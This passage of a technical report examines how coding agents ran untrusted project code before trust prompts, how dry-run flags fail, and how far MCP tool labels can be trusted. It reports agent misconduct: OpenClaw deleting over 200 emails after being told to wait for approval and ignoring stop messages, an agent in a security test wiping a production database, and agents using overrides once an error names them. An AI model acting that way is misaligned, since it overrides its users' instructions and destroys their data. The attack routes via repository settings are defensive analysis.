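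An older option, --ignore-scripts, let users turn scripts off, but a dependency that npm fetched with Git could include a settings file naming a different program to use as Git. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) says that code could run this way even with scripts off. Version 12 therefore also refuses Git dependencies by default, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

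The new defaults protect developers from a project's dependencies, but not from the project itself. npm still runs the project's own install scripts. The project also contains the list of dependencies whose install scripts may run, so the stranger who wrote the plugin has already chosen them. A developer who runs "npm install" to review the plugin therefore gains little from the change.

### Agents that ran project code before the trust prompt

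Coding agents also ask whether the user trusts a folder, but several advisories from 2025 and 2026 describe agents that ran a project's code or applied its settings before the user answered. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reports such a bug in the startup dialog of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Another advisory listed by GitLab concerns a command that Claude Code ran to check the user's version of Yarn, another JavaScript package tool. Yarn reads the project's settings even when only printing its version number, and those settings can load plugins or name a different copy of Yarn. Code from the project could therefore run before the user accepted the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in an automatic update.

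OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code read a project's settings before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A project could therefore prevent the dialog from appearing by selecting a mode that skips permission checks. Version 2.1.53 fixed the problem.

A project can also do harm without running a program. Corgea's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* describes a setting that changed where Claude Code sent its requests. Claude Code used the new address before it showed the trust prompt, so it could send the user's API key, which works like a password for a paid account, to an attacker's server.

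Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature that gives an agent a separate copy of the project to work in. While preparing the copy, Cursor ran commands supplied by the project before the user had trusted the folder. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor fixed this in three days, then closed the bug report as informative.

The most widespread case involved Git's helper program. On 1 September 2026, the security company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents. These agents run commands such as "git status" at startup to find the current branch and what has changed. If the folder's settings named a helper, Git ran it with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without asking for approval. According to Heaton, this happened in Claude Code and Hermes Agent before the user had accepted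 the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in.

This flaw only affects a project folder that arrives with a .git folder already inside, as the plugin's zip file might. Downloading a project with "git clone" avoids it because the command doesn't copy the project's Git settings. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that Claude Code, Cursor and Goose had fixes by publication. Codex, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable, and a second route into Claude Code remained open.

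The flaw was fairly easy to find. VS Code had fixed the same flaw in 2021, as paddo (2026) points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, and five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated earlier ones. Anthropic had already fixed it in Claude Code after another company found it in April, but it came back in June. An agent's maker has to protect every call to Git, because one new unprotected startup check is enough to bring the flaw back.

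grith, a company that sells a security tool for agents, tested three configurations of Git. The helper ran under the normal settings. It also ran with safe.bareRepository, a protection from 2022 that people often recommend. It did not run when the caller blanked the helper setting for that one command, which Claude Code now does on every call. This stops the helper, but not the other programs on King's list.

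### Trusting a project in order to review it

A trust prompt often asks users for a judgement they can't make yet. A developer who wants an agent to review a plugin for safety is first asked whether the plugin is safe. VS Code's Restricted Mode helps people who read the files themselves, but it turns agents off, so the developer has to trust the plugin before an agent in the editor can review it.

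It is unclear how often developers say no to these prompts, but the prompts make it easy to say yes. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares their wording. Claude Code asks whether the folder is "a project you created or one you trust", and the default answer is yes. An earlier version warned that the project could execute code through MCP servers and let the user trust the folder with those servers turned off, but the newer prompt doesn't offer that option. Google's Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, so a careful user can check them.

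According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI apply a folder's trust to every later change in it, including new files, and their makers consider this the intended behaviour. If someone adds a hostile setting months after the user trusted a harmless project, the tools don't show a new prompt.

Codex is stricter about hooks, which are commands that run at set points in an agent's session. It stores a fingerprint of each hook's definition and requires approval again if the definition changes. Datadog Security Labs points out that the fingerprint doesn't cover the script the hook runs. The company also got code to run in trusted projects without using hooks. Codex started a local MCP server defined by the project, and Claude Code's startup check ran a program from the project in place of Git. Both happened before the user typed a prompt.

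Disabling dangerous settings one at a time is unreliable because any tool may have a setting that runs a program. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a 2026 worm that started the same malicious program from seven settings files, for editors, agents and package tools. A reviewer has to find every such file, because the attack succeeds if any one of them works. VS Code's security advice to check tasks, hooks and MCP commands before trusting a project is sensible, but it covers only the places it lists.

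Static metadata is a better remedy where a format exists, because a tool can read a version number from a text file without running anything. But it can't replace a build script that generates code, and pip 25.0 ran the build even when it had the static data. For unfamiliar projects, Datadog Security Labs recommends a disposable environment without sensitive passwords or keys. Project code can still run there, but it has much less to steal or damage.

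Reviewing a repository is therefore not read-only by default. Even if the agent only opens text files, its host may already have called Git or started an MCP server. In a thorough review, the agent also has to install the project's dependencies and run its tests to find out whether the code works.

A host could offer a stricter review in which the agent reads the files as plain text, ignores the project's settings, and doesn't call Git, package tools or language servers. The agent could still spot a suspicious install script or a test file that deletes reports, but it would also read any instructions the plugin's author had planted for it. To find out whether the tests pass, the agent would have to run the plugin's code, which the developer should approve as a separate step.

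## Dry-run flags that are ignored or only partly honoured

Many command-line programs offer a dry run, usually through a flag such as --dry-run. The program's author has to write code that recognises the flag, passes it to every part of the program that changes something, and stops those parts from making changes. If the author misses one of these steps, the preview can make real changes. For example, pip's dry run can execute packages' setup code.

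### How one missing argument makes a dry run real

Suppose the document server's developer writes a script to delete three old reports:

```
# clean.py
import sys

def delete_report(store, n, dry_run=False):
    if dry_run:
        print("would delete report", n)
    else:
        del store[n]

def clean_up(store, old, dry_run=False):
    for n in old:
        delete_report(store, n)      # forgets to pass dry_run on

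if __name__ == "__main__":
    clean_up(open_store(), [15, 16, 17], "--dry-run" in sys.argv)
```

When the developer runs "python clean.py --dry-run", the last line checks for the flag and calls clean_up with dry_run set to True. But clean_up doesn't pass that value to delete_report, which uses its default, False. The script deletes all three reports and prints nothing. Python raises no error, because a caller may leave out any argument that has a default.

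A test of delete_report alone, with dry_run=True, would pass. To catch the mistake, the developer has to start from the outermost function and compare the data before and after:

```
def test_dry_run_changes_nothing():
    store = {15: "North", 16: "South", 17: "East"}
    before = dict(store)
    clean_up(store, [15, 16, 17], dry_run=True)
    assert store == before
```

This test fails because the store is empty at the end, but it would miss changes outside the store. If the script also emailed the reports' owners, the developer would need to replace the mail program with a stand-in that fails the test when the script calls it.

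The script's second fault is that it searches for the exact text "--dry-run" and ignores everything else, so somebody who types "--dryrun" gets a real deletion. Standard tools for reading flags usually stop with an error on an unknown flag. In a discussion about letting Go's *flag* package ignore unknown flags, one participant warned that a user could mistype a flag and discover only several resource-intensive steps later that the program had ignored it, perhaps after deleting or overwriting something.

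Removing the default from delete_report would make the script safer. Python would then stop at the faulty call, before the first deletion.

The developers of MongoDB's driver for Go made a similar mistake in a real release in 2026. According to MongoDB's *Orphaned Release Tag Caused by Unset dry_run Input in pre-publish*, their release file didn't supply a dry_run value to the shared release tools, so the value became an empty string. The tools published the tag for version 2.7.0 but didn't merge the release into the main branch, because that step ran only if dry_run was exactly "false". The tag pointed to a commit that belonged to no branch, and nothing in the process reported a failure.

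The ticket proposes "false" as the default, so forgetting to set the value results in a complete, real release. This is reasonable for a release tool, where the problem was the half-finished release. But clean.py deleted the reports because it had the same default.

### Flags that don't reach the next program

A program often passes part of its work to another program, a plugin or a server, and has to pass on the dry-run flag too.

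In PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, the standard dry-run switch is -WhatIf. It sets a variable inside the function that receives it, and functions called from there can usually read the variable too. A function in a separate script module can't, because the module shares only global variables with the script that calls it (Microsoft, 2014).

Microsoft (2022) demonstrates the effect with a related switch, -Confirm, which should make PowerShell ask before a risky step. PowerShell asked when one function called another in the same module. After the outer function was moved into its own module, the inner one did "something dangerous" without asking. The post lists -WhatIf among the switches that behave the same way. A script run with -WhatIf can therefore print what its own code would do while a function it calls from another module actually deletes files. To prevent this, the script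 can pass -WhatIf explicitly in each call, or the inner function can look up the caller's setting.

A server can lose the flag too. Lukas (2026) tested a plugin for the note-taking program Inkdrop by running its publish command with --dry-run. The plugin registry's public activity feed then showed a new entry that linked to a plugin that didn't exist. Inkdrop's developer, Takuya Matsuyama, found that the code for the feed never checked the flag, and fixed it. The next day Lukas tried again and got another entry. The publishing program, it turned out, sent the flag to the server only for new packages:

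```
if (isNewPackage) {
  form.append('repository', repositoryId)
  form.append('dryrun', dryrun ? 'true' : 'false')
}
```

The server received an ordinary publish request for an existing package. Matsuyama fixed this as well, in version 1.0.3 of the program. Two separate faults had the same symptom, so fixing the server alone wasn't enough.

### Setup steps and other work around the main action

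A programmer who adds a dry-run flag may suppress the main action but overlook what the program does before, after or alongside it. GNU make, which builds software from recipes in a file called a makefile, runs some recipes during a dry run on purpose. With the flag -n, make prints the commands it would run. But according to *Instead of Executing Recipes*, a page of the manual on manpagez, it still executes some recipes, including any needed to update other makefiles that the main one includes.

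It also executes any line that starts with a plus sign or contains $(MAKE), the usual way to start a second make in a subfolder, as manpagez's *MAKE Variable* describes. This exception has a good purpose, since the second make has to start before it can print its own commands, and it receives the -n flag too. But the exception applies to the whole line:

```
clean:
	rm -rf old-reports && $(MAKE) -C archive clean
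```

The `-n` flag tells make to print a recipe's commands without running them, but make still runs any line that contains `$(MAKE)`. Suppose the `clean` recipe has a single line that deletes the old-reports folder with `rm` and then calls `$(MAKE)`. Someone who types `make -n clean` to see what the recipe would delete loses the folder, although the second make inherits the flag and only prints its commands. If the `rm` command is on its own line, `make -n clean` prints it without deleting anything.

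Makefiles can also run shell commands while make is still reading them. If a makefile gets its version number from $(shell ./next-version.sh), and that script adds one to a counter, every dry run uses up a version number.

Users of the backup program Duplicati have reported dry runs that deleted files. In *Database recreate doesn't play well with --dry-run*, one user asked Duplicati to rebuild its local database in a dry run. It deleted the live database file without first making its usual copy, which made the dry run harder to reverse than a normal run. Another user reported that the command for removing broken files "purged for real" despite the flag. In a later thread, *Dry-run Flag Not Documented Correctly*, a user lost a file from a backup in the same way but couldn't reproduce the problem, so that report is weaker evidence.

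A dry run can also cause damage later. According to *Interrupted dry-run backup causes missing chunks in subsequent backup*, interrupting a dry run of another backup program, Duplicacy, left two files in its cache. The user believed that later backups relied on those files and skipped data that the dry run had never uploaded. Another forum member objected that this made no sense, because a dry run uploads nothing. But that would explain the fault, since the files would have recorded progress that hadn't happened.

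### Checking the flag where the program writes

A large program may start changes in hundreds of places but carry them out in only a few functions, so a check in those functions also protects against mistakes elsewhere. *Incremental-recursive, list-only "rsync --delete" tries to clean out working dir* (McCutchen, 2007) describes an example from tests of version 3.0.0 of rsync, a program for copying files. McCutchen used the --delete option with a mode that should only list files, and rsync tried to remove the folder it was listing. The code that started the deletion didn't check for list-only mode, but the code that asks the operating system to delete things did, and it refused the request. McCutchen thought that "serious data loss" might have followed without that check.

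axion-release, a tool for publishing new versions of software, applies this idea to its whole dry run. According to axion-release's *Dry run*, the tool still reads from the repository, but it replaces every write with a function that prints a line such as "creating tag with name: v0.8.2". Its authors don't have to remember the flag in each feature, provided that each feature writes through the same functions. GitHub's "stale" action, which labels and closes inactive issues, needed a repair in 2021 because its dry run had added labels and updated issues. The title of the repair by Testelin (2021), *fix(dry-run): forbid mutations in dry-run*, states the rule it had broken.

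This design doesn't cover other programs. If a feature starts a separate command to upload a file, that command won't use the replacement functions.

### Previews that leave something out

Some dry runs change nothing but still mislead, because they examine or report only part of the real run. Ansible, a tool that configures many servers from one file, has a dry run called check mode. Ansible does its work through modules, such as one that creates users. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, modules that don't support check mode "report nothing and do nothing". This is safer than running them, but a short report may mean either that little would change or that Ansible skipped most of the work. According to *Check mode and diff*, from the cloud company IONOS, only the user-management modules in its Ansible collection support check mode. If a file uses the collection to create servers,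 a dry run won't report them.

Skipped tasks also affect later ones. If a task runs a command to check whether a disk is full, and the next task deletes old files only if it is, check mode can't determine whether the files would be deleted. Users can exempt the first task from check mode so that it runs. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* warns that an exempted task makes real changes during the dry run. The exemption is useful for a command that only measures disk space, but whoever adds it has to be right that the command changes nothing.

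rsync's dry run can omit a deletion altogether. One of its options removes the original files after copying them. When the source and destination are the same folder, this deletes all the files in it but leaves the subfolders, as Korb (2022), in *[3.1.3] --remove-source-files $SRC/ $SRC/*, confirmed. rsync doesn't list these removals in its output, so the dry run "gives no clue" that they would happen.

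*Purge dry run terror* describes the opposite error. A Duplicati user received an email reporting that 750,000 files had been purged, with no mention that it was a dry run. The user checked the backup and could still restore files from it.

Several flags sound like dry runs but don't prevent all of a command's changes. IONOS warns that Ansible's diff mode, which shows the state before and after, makes the changes unless the user also turns on check mode. In Django, a web framework, "migrate --check" reports whether any planned database changes haven't been applied. Adding --prune still deletes records of old changes, because the two options work independently. One Django developer saw no strong reason to forbid the combination, while another, Adam Johnson, wanted the program to reject it because using the two together makes no sense.

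### Dry runs that test only permissions

Amazon's cloud service for renting servers, EC2, accepts a parameter called DryRun. AWS's *dryRun* defines it as a check of whether the caller has permission for an operation. Suppose an agent wants to know what would happen if it deleted the server that runs the document system:

```
aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-0a17 --dry-run
```

If the account has permission to delete the server, AWS replies to the dry run with an error called DryRunOperation. Otherwise, it returns UnauthorizedOperation. The reply doesn't include the fact that staff are using the server or that its disk holds the only copy of report 17. An agent that expects a preview may take the permission as a sign that the deletion is harmless. Because a successful check returns an error, an agent may also read DryRunOperation as a failure and repeat the command without the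 flag.

The same parameter checks more in other Amazon services. In KMS, which manages encryption keys, it also checks whether the caller's parameters are valid. AWS charges for these dry runs as ordinary requests and counts them towards the account's limits, so a program that tests every call first uses up its allowance twice as fast. Kinesis, which handles data streams, gained a DryRun parameter on 1 September 2026. According to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026), it checks whether a request would succeed, and does so without reading or writing any data. Users therefore have to look up what a dry run covers for each service, even within AWS.

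### Changes between the preview and the real run

Even an accurate dry run can be out of date a minute later. Suppose clean.py reports at 9:00 that it would delete reports 15, 16 and 17 because nobody has edited them for five years. At 9:05 Maria adds new figures to report 17. At 9:10 the developer starts the real run from the 9:00 list, and it deletes report 17, including Maria's new figures.

In September 2026, Backslash Security tested whether Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, would notice that a fact had changed since it read it. The company let the agent read a fact, changed the fact without telling it, and then asked it to act. The agent used the old value. In one setup it wiped a production database, and in another it wrote a configuration with login checks disabled. The tests show that the agent couldn't be relied on to check again before acting, but they were traps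 set by a security company, so they don't measure how often facts change at the wrong moment in ordinary work.

To keep the real run consistent with the preview, the dry run can record a version number for each report, and the real run can have the server delete report 17 only if it is still at version 4. The server has to check the version and delete the report in a single step, because otherwise Maria could save her figures in between.

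### Kubernetes rejects what it can't preview

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, expects its components to honour dry runs. When someone requests a change, such as starting a new copy of the document server, Kubernetes may first call extensions called admission webhooks. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes these as HTTP callbacks that receive requests and act on them. One may check the new settings against company rules, and another may alter them. A dry run on the server goes through the same steps but doesn't store the result.

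A webhook can do anything, including reserving an address in another system. Kubernetes' *Add admission api changes to dry run kep* therefore requires each webhook to register its support for dry runs, and Kubernetes would reject any dry-run request that involves a webhook that hasn't done so. It also includes a plan to check all the built-in controllers and change those with side effects.

The declaration is a field called sideEffects. A copy of the programming reference published by Materialize, a database company, gives the possible values:

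| Declared value | Meaning | What Kubernetes does with a dry-run request |
|---|---|---|
| None | The webhook never has side effects | Calls the webhook |
| NoneOnDryRun | It has side effects but suppresses them in a dry run | Calls the webhook and marks the request as a dry run |
| Some or Unknown | It has side effects, or nobody has declared whether it does | Rejects the request |

The current version of the interface accepts only the first two values for new webhooks. Webhooks created under an older version may still have the others.

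Failing closed in this way can block harmless dry runs. In *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user of Elastic's search software got the error "does not support dry run" because the software's webhook still had the value Unknown. The webhook's name suggests that it only validated settings, so the dry run would probably have been harmless. In a more serious case, Koski reports in *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* that the webhook created by Juju, a tool for deploying software, kept the networking program Istio from finishing its setup, apparently because Istio's own checks used dry runs. Juju's developers released a fix. In both cases the user got a visible error instead of an unnoticed change, and somebody could trace the error to the missing declaration.

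Kubernetes can't verify the declaration, however, so the contract protects users from missing declarations but not from false ones. Kopf, a framework for writing such extensions in Python, fills in the declaration by default, and according to Kopf's *Admission control*, that default is that a handler has no side effects. An author who never thinks about the question therefore declares this by accident, and Kubernetes sends dry-run requests to a handler that may write something every time.

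### Agents that rely on a dry run

There seem to be few, if any, well-documented cases of an AI agent causing damage by inventing a dry-run flag or trusting a broken one. Most such mistakes would leave little trace, because a program that rejects an invented flag returns an error and changes nothing.

Agents sometimes invent commands, so they could also invent a dry-run flag. *ClawsBench (2026)*, a test of agents in simulated office software, counted calls that used nonexistent commands or the wrong HTTP method. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code made 59 calls to Slack with the wrong method, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in OpenClaw put the wrong service name in 40 commands. These counts cover models from early 2026 and don't separate out dry-run flags.

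A host can catch many invented flags before running a command. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker that compares each flag with the program's help text. In a test on 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 91.6% of invalid long flags, the kind that includes --dry-run. It also rejected 10% of valid commands, always because it had missed a real flag in the help text. For about 9% of the programs, the checker found no flags to compare and let the commands through. Homemade scripts like clean.py often have no help text, and are also the most likely to ignore a flag they don't recognise. The check establishes only that a flag exists, so Inkdrop's --dry-run would have passed.

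Some safeguards rely too heavily on the dry-run flag. *Prevent Accidental npm publish*, by yurukusa, describes a guard for Claude Code that blocks package-publishing commands but allows "npm publish --dry-run". The exception makes sense for npm, because its dry run has many users who would notice a failure. The same exception for Inkdrop's command would have let an agent post to the public feed.

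The closest documented accident involved an instruction instead of a flag. In February 2026 the agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for approval before acting on her email. It kept deleting while she typed messages telling it to stop. Yue's own explanation, reported in TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), is that OpenClaw summarised the older part of the conversation to stay within the model's limits, and the summary left out her instruction. That matches the fault in clean.py, where the dry-run setting reached the outer function but not the inner one.

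A host can avoid this by storing the requirement outside the conversation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance (2026)* considers what a record of the user's consent would have changed. If the agent had used a dedicated email tool, the record would have identified each deletion as unapproved. If it had used a shell command, the record would have shown that the command was unapproved, but not which emails it deleted.

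Some hosts offer a planning mode, in which the agent should prepare its work without carrying it out. In *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, one user of the code editor Cursor reported that an agent in this mode had killed a test run on a second computer, where 69 files then appeared as deleted. The cause isn't clear.

### Programs that preview unless told to write

The opposite design makes the preview the default and requires an explicit flag for the real run. If clean.py deleted reports only when it received apply=True, the forgotten argument would have produced a harmless list, and so would a mistyped flag. The design doesn't help with a write that never checks the mode, so a feed like Inkdrop's would publish its entry in either mode.

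Sanity, which makes software for managing website content, uses this default for bulk document changes. Its migrations are dry runs unless the user adds --no-dry-run, in which case the program also asks for confirmation. OpenClaw says its tool for importing settings from other agents has separate commands for the preview and the real run, "migrate plan" and "migrate apply". A host can distinguish two commands more easily than it can interpret a flag, so it could allow the preview but ask the user before the real run.

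When a dry run is the default, people who want the real run can forget to ask for it. A nightly job without the flag for a real run would report success for months while the disk filled up. The database company Supabase changed its release process in 2026 for a related reason. The job is meant to repair failed releases, which a dry run can't do. *fix(ci): make release re-cut reliable after stale-bytes runs* explains that manual runs had started as dry runs unless somebody unticked a box, and that the change made them real by default.

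An agent can also add the flag itself. Prisma, which makes database tools, observes that agents often use an override as soon as an error message names it. An explicit flag protects well against forgetting, but it does not stop an agent that has decided to go ahead.

A program can do without a dry-run flag by printing its actions as text. A reader of Warne (2026), *In praise of dry run*, writes programs that print the commands for changing files instead of touching the files themselves. The reader checks these commands and then passes them to the shell. The preview and the real run therefore contain the same commands, though the files may have changed in the meantime.

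*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for agents that lets a command run for real but holds its file changes in a separate area. The user then reviews which files the command created, altered or deleted, and types "yolo commit" to keep the changes or "yolo abort" to discard them. The agent can't commit the changes itself. Programs don't need a working dry-run flag for this. YoloFS can hold back only file changes, so an email or a published package would already have gone out by the time of the review.

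## What tools declare about themselves and what their code does

Kubernetes rejects a dry run when an extension hasn't declared its side effects. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has similar declarations for agents' tools, but they are optional, and a tool without them works as usual. An agent therefore often picks a tool based on a few lines of text that nobody has compared with the tool's code.

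### What an agent learns about a tool

Before an agent can use a server's tools, the host asks the server for a list of them. One entry from the document server might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "open_report",
  "description": "Return the text of a report.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "number": { "type": "integer" } },
    "required": ["number"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
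}
```

The developer provides a plain-language description of what the tool does and an input schema that lists the arguments it accepts. The model chooses a tool and writes the call from these. It can't inspect the tool's code, so if open_report also emails the report's owner, the model can't take that into account unless the developer mentions it.

Some developers provide no description. MCP's Python software can take a tool's description from a comment at the top of its function, and if the developer hasn't written one, the tool has no description. Shi and colleagues found 2,170 such tools among 19,200 (11.3%).

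The annotations are labels for the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) makes them optional. One is just a display title, and the Model Context Protocol schema defines the other four as follows:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy something; if false, it only adds | true |
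| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | true |

The second and third labels apply only to tools that aren't read-only. If a developer leaves out all four, the host should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, has further effects each time it runs, and interacts with the outside world.

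A web search is read-only but sends the search terms to another company, which is why readOnlyHint needs openWorldHint beside it. When both are set to true, a host can at least detect that the read involves an outside system. It can't determine whether the danger is private data going out or untrusted text coming back, because openWorldHint covers both.

Each label applies to the whole tool, although the tool's effect may depend on its arguments. The execute_sql tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* runs queries on BigQuery but also accepts statements that delete rows or drop tables. A read-only label would be false for those statements, but without the label a host has to treat a simple lookup as a possible deletion. Even a lookup leaves a trace, because Google tags each query as coming from the MCP server.

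A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether to add annotations that a server works out at run time, but it can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the 28 July 2026 revision, lists no change to the four labels.

### Labels that a host can't trust

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced annotations in March 2025. While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but asked how a client could use the flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. A post on the MCP blog calls the outcome a compromise. Every annotation is a hint, hosts must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server, and each host decides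 how much weight to give it.

The protocol doesn't stop a dishonest server from labelling a file-deleting tool as read-only. The post acknowledges this and doesn't present annotations as enforcement. A guarantee that a tool can't send data out should come from network controls or a sandbox. As a test for new annotations, the post proposes that they should remain useful even if some servers get them wrong. If an annotation is valuable only when it is true, the protocol should enforce it somewhere else.

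readOnlyHint does badly on that test. Its main use is to let a host skip a confirmation, which makes sense only if the label is true, and the post concedes that a host can't act on it when it comes from an untrusted server. destructiveHint is easier to defend, because a host that wrongly believes a server's warning loses only the time it takes to ask an unnecessary question. The labels that reassure need far more trust than the labels that warn.

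Trusting the server doesn't fully answer Spahr-Summers's question either. Suppose a developer trusted by the company that runs the document server labelled open_report as read-only in January, and a colleague added the email to the owner in June. The label is now false, although nobody lied. A host needs to know whether the server's author is honest and whether the author still knows what the code does.

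Five proposals for further annotations were open when the post appeared, including one for tools that handle secrets. More labels would let honest servers describe their tools more fully, but users would still have to decide whether to trust each label. Some risks also come from combinations of tools. A tool that searches a user's email is much more dangerous if the same agent has another tool that can send messages to strangers, and no label on the search tool can show that.

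### How many tools have labels

Trofimov and Novikov counted the annotations on tools in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, as it stood on 27 July 2026. Of its 18,688 servers, 9,234 had a web address, and the researchers requested a tool list from each of these without calling any tools. Just over half (4,838) returned at least one tool, which gave 98,291 tools. Of these, 74.0% had at least one of the four annotations, and 61.7% had all four.

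Much of this annotation comes from a single publisher. Its 1,274 servers supply 44,227 tools, or 45.0% of the total, and all of those tools have all four annotations. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools have at least one annotation and 30.3% have all four. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) drops from 39.9% of tools to 7.3%.

Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a label is weak evidence that anybody chose it. Some companies generate labels by rule. StackOne supplies agents with tools for other firms' software, and its *mcp tool annotations* explains that the company computes the labels from a single entry for each action, such as "read" or "delete", and has added them across its whole catalogue. This keeps the labels consistent and saves work, but a label can only be as accurate as its entry. If somebody classifies opening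 a report as "read", the tool gets `readOnlyHint: true` even if opening the report sends its owner an email.

A full set of labels may also be less informative than it looks. In the census, 65.8% of tools have a destructiveHint, but most of those tools are also labeled read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructiveHint that applies, and 3.1% are labeled as possibly destructive.

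In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found far fewer labels. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the servers that people install on their own computers as npm packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 servers that started had 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of these had no annotations. Developers seemed to decide whether to annotate tools once for a whole server, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool and 122 had none.

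The census's 74.0% is the share of tools with labels, while the other study's 58.8% is the share without. In the census, 26.0% of tools have no labels, or 47.2% if the large publisher is left out. That publisher therefore accounts for about 21 of the 33 percentage points between the two studies' shares of unlabeled tools.

The remaining 12 points could partly reflect where the servers run. The census covers remote servers, while Afsar's sample covers servers that run on the user's machine. A company that hosts a server for customers may have more reason to label its tools than a hobbyist who publishes a package, though neither study tested this. Chance may also play a large part. The biggest server in Afsar's sample has 300 tools, almost 11% of the total. Because each server labels all its tools or none, that one server could shift the result by almost 11 points.

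Developers who try only well-known servers will probably overestimate how common annotations are. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 reference and popular servers, 41.5% of the tools had none, 17 percentage points less than in the random sample.

A missing label is less dangerous than a false one. If the host follows the defaults, it asks the user an unnecessary question before an unlabelled lookup, but a false read-only label can let a change go ahead without any question. Neither study measured how many labels are false, because neither compared the labels with what the tools do.

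### How DCIChecker compares descriptions with code

Shi and colleagues found their inconsistent tools with a program called DCIChecker. They treat a tool as a description D, which includes its name and input schema, and a body of code C. From D they derive the functions and effects that a reader would expect, Φ_claim and Ψ_claim. From C they derive the actual ones, Φ_act and Ψ_act. A tool is inconsistent if

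Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The functions in a tool's description must exactly match those in its code, so a tool is inconsistent if its description lists a function the code lacks. The code's effects only have to be among those the description discloses, so a description may mention an email that the tool never sends. For open_report, the set of disclosed effects, Ψ_claim, is empty, while the set of actual effects, Ψ_act, contains the email to the owner, so the tool fails the condition on effects.

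DCIChecker first locates the function behind each tool. It then traces the function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and notes sensitive steps such as network requests. It gives the tool's description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asks in one prompt whether they are consistent and in another whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to ask the model to weigh the two explanations and decide.

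The two prompts are necessary because the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. The researchers checked 400 real tools by hand, half of which DCIChecker had flagged. The first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. With all three steps, DCIChecker flagged 200 tools, of which 192 were inconsistent, a precision of 96%. It found 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools, a recall of 97.46%.

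The recall figure is too high for the whole collection. Half of the tools in the sample were ones DCIChecker had flagged, but in the collection it flagged only 1,907 of 17,030, or 11.2%. It missed five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, and at that rate it would have missed about 378 of the other 15,123. About 1,831 of the flagged tools would be real cases, so recall comes to

1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%.

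This estimate is rough because it rests on only five misses. It would raise the share of inconsistent tools from 11.2% to about 13%.

Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the 1,907 cases, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8% of the tools audited. The most common fault, at 35.4%, is a description that includes something the code doesn't do.

The true share of tools with undeclared effects is probably higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main fault. One tool's description says it runs SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but its code runs any statement it receives and commits the changes. The researchers note both an exaggerated promise and an undeclared change of data, so the 24.8% may not include the undeclared change.

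Other tools in the study look like harmless reads. One returns the text of a document but also saves intermediate files to disk each time. Another, according to its description, converts a local PDF file to Markdown, a simple text format, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. A user who chose that tool to keep a confidential contract on their own computer would have sent the contract to that service.

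An agent's risk depends heavily on which servers it uses. About 8% of the servers (183 of 2,214) account for 60% of the inconsistent tools, while DCIChecker detected none in 65% of servers. Developers may repeat habits and reuse templates across tools, so one misleading description is a reason to check the server's other tools.

The study doesn't measure how often readOnlyHint is wrong, because its definition of a description excludes annotations. The 2.8% figure also covers all tools, including those that are described as writing data. DCIChecker needs the source code, which in this study was always Python. Outsiders may not have the code for a server that runs on another company's machines, and even published code may differ from the version in use.

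### Why MCPDiFF's figure measures something else

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), produced a similar figure by a different method. It applied a program called MCPDiFF to 10,240 servers. The program traces which functions call each other, then uses a language model to summarise what each chain of calls does and what the project's documentation says. It converts the summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and measures how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covers. The match was between 40% and 80% for 1,079 servers and below 40% for another 314. Together these make up 13.6% of the servers, which the paper gives as about 13%.

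| | DCIChecker | MCPDiFF |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One tool | One server |
| Text compared with the code | The tool's name, input schema and description | The project's README and manifest files |
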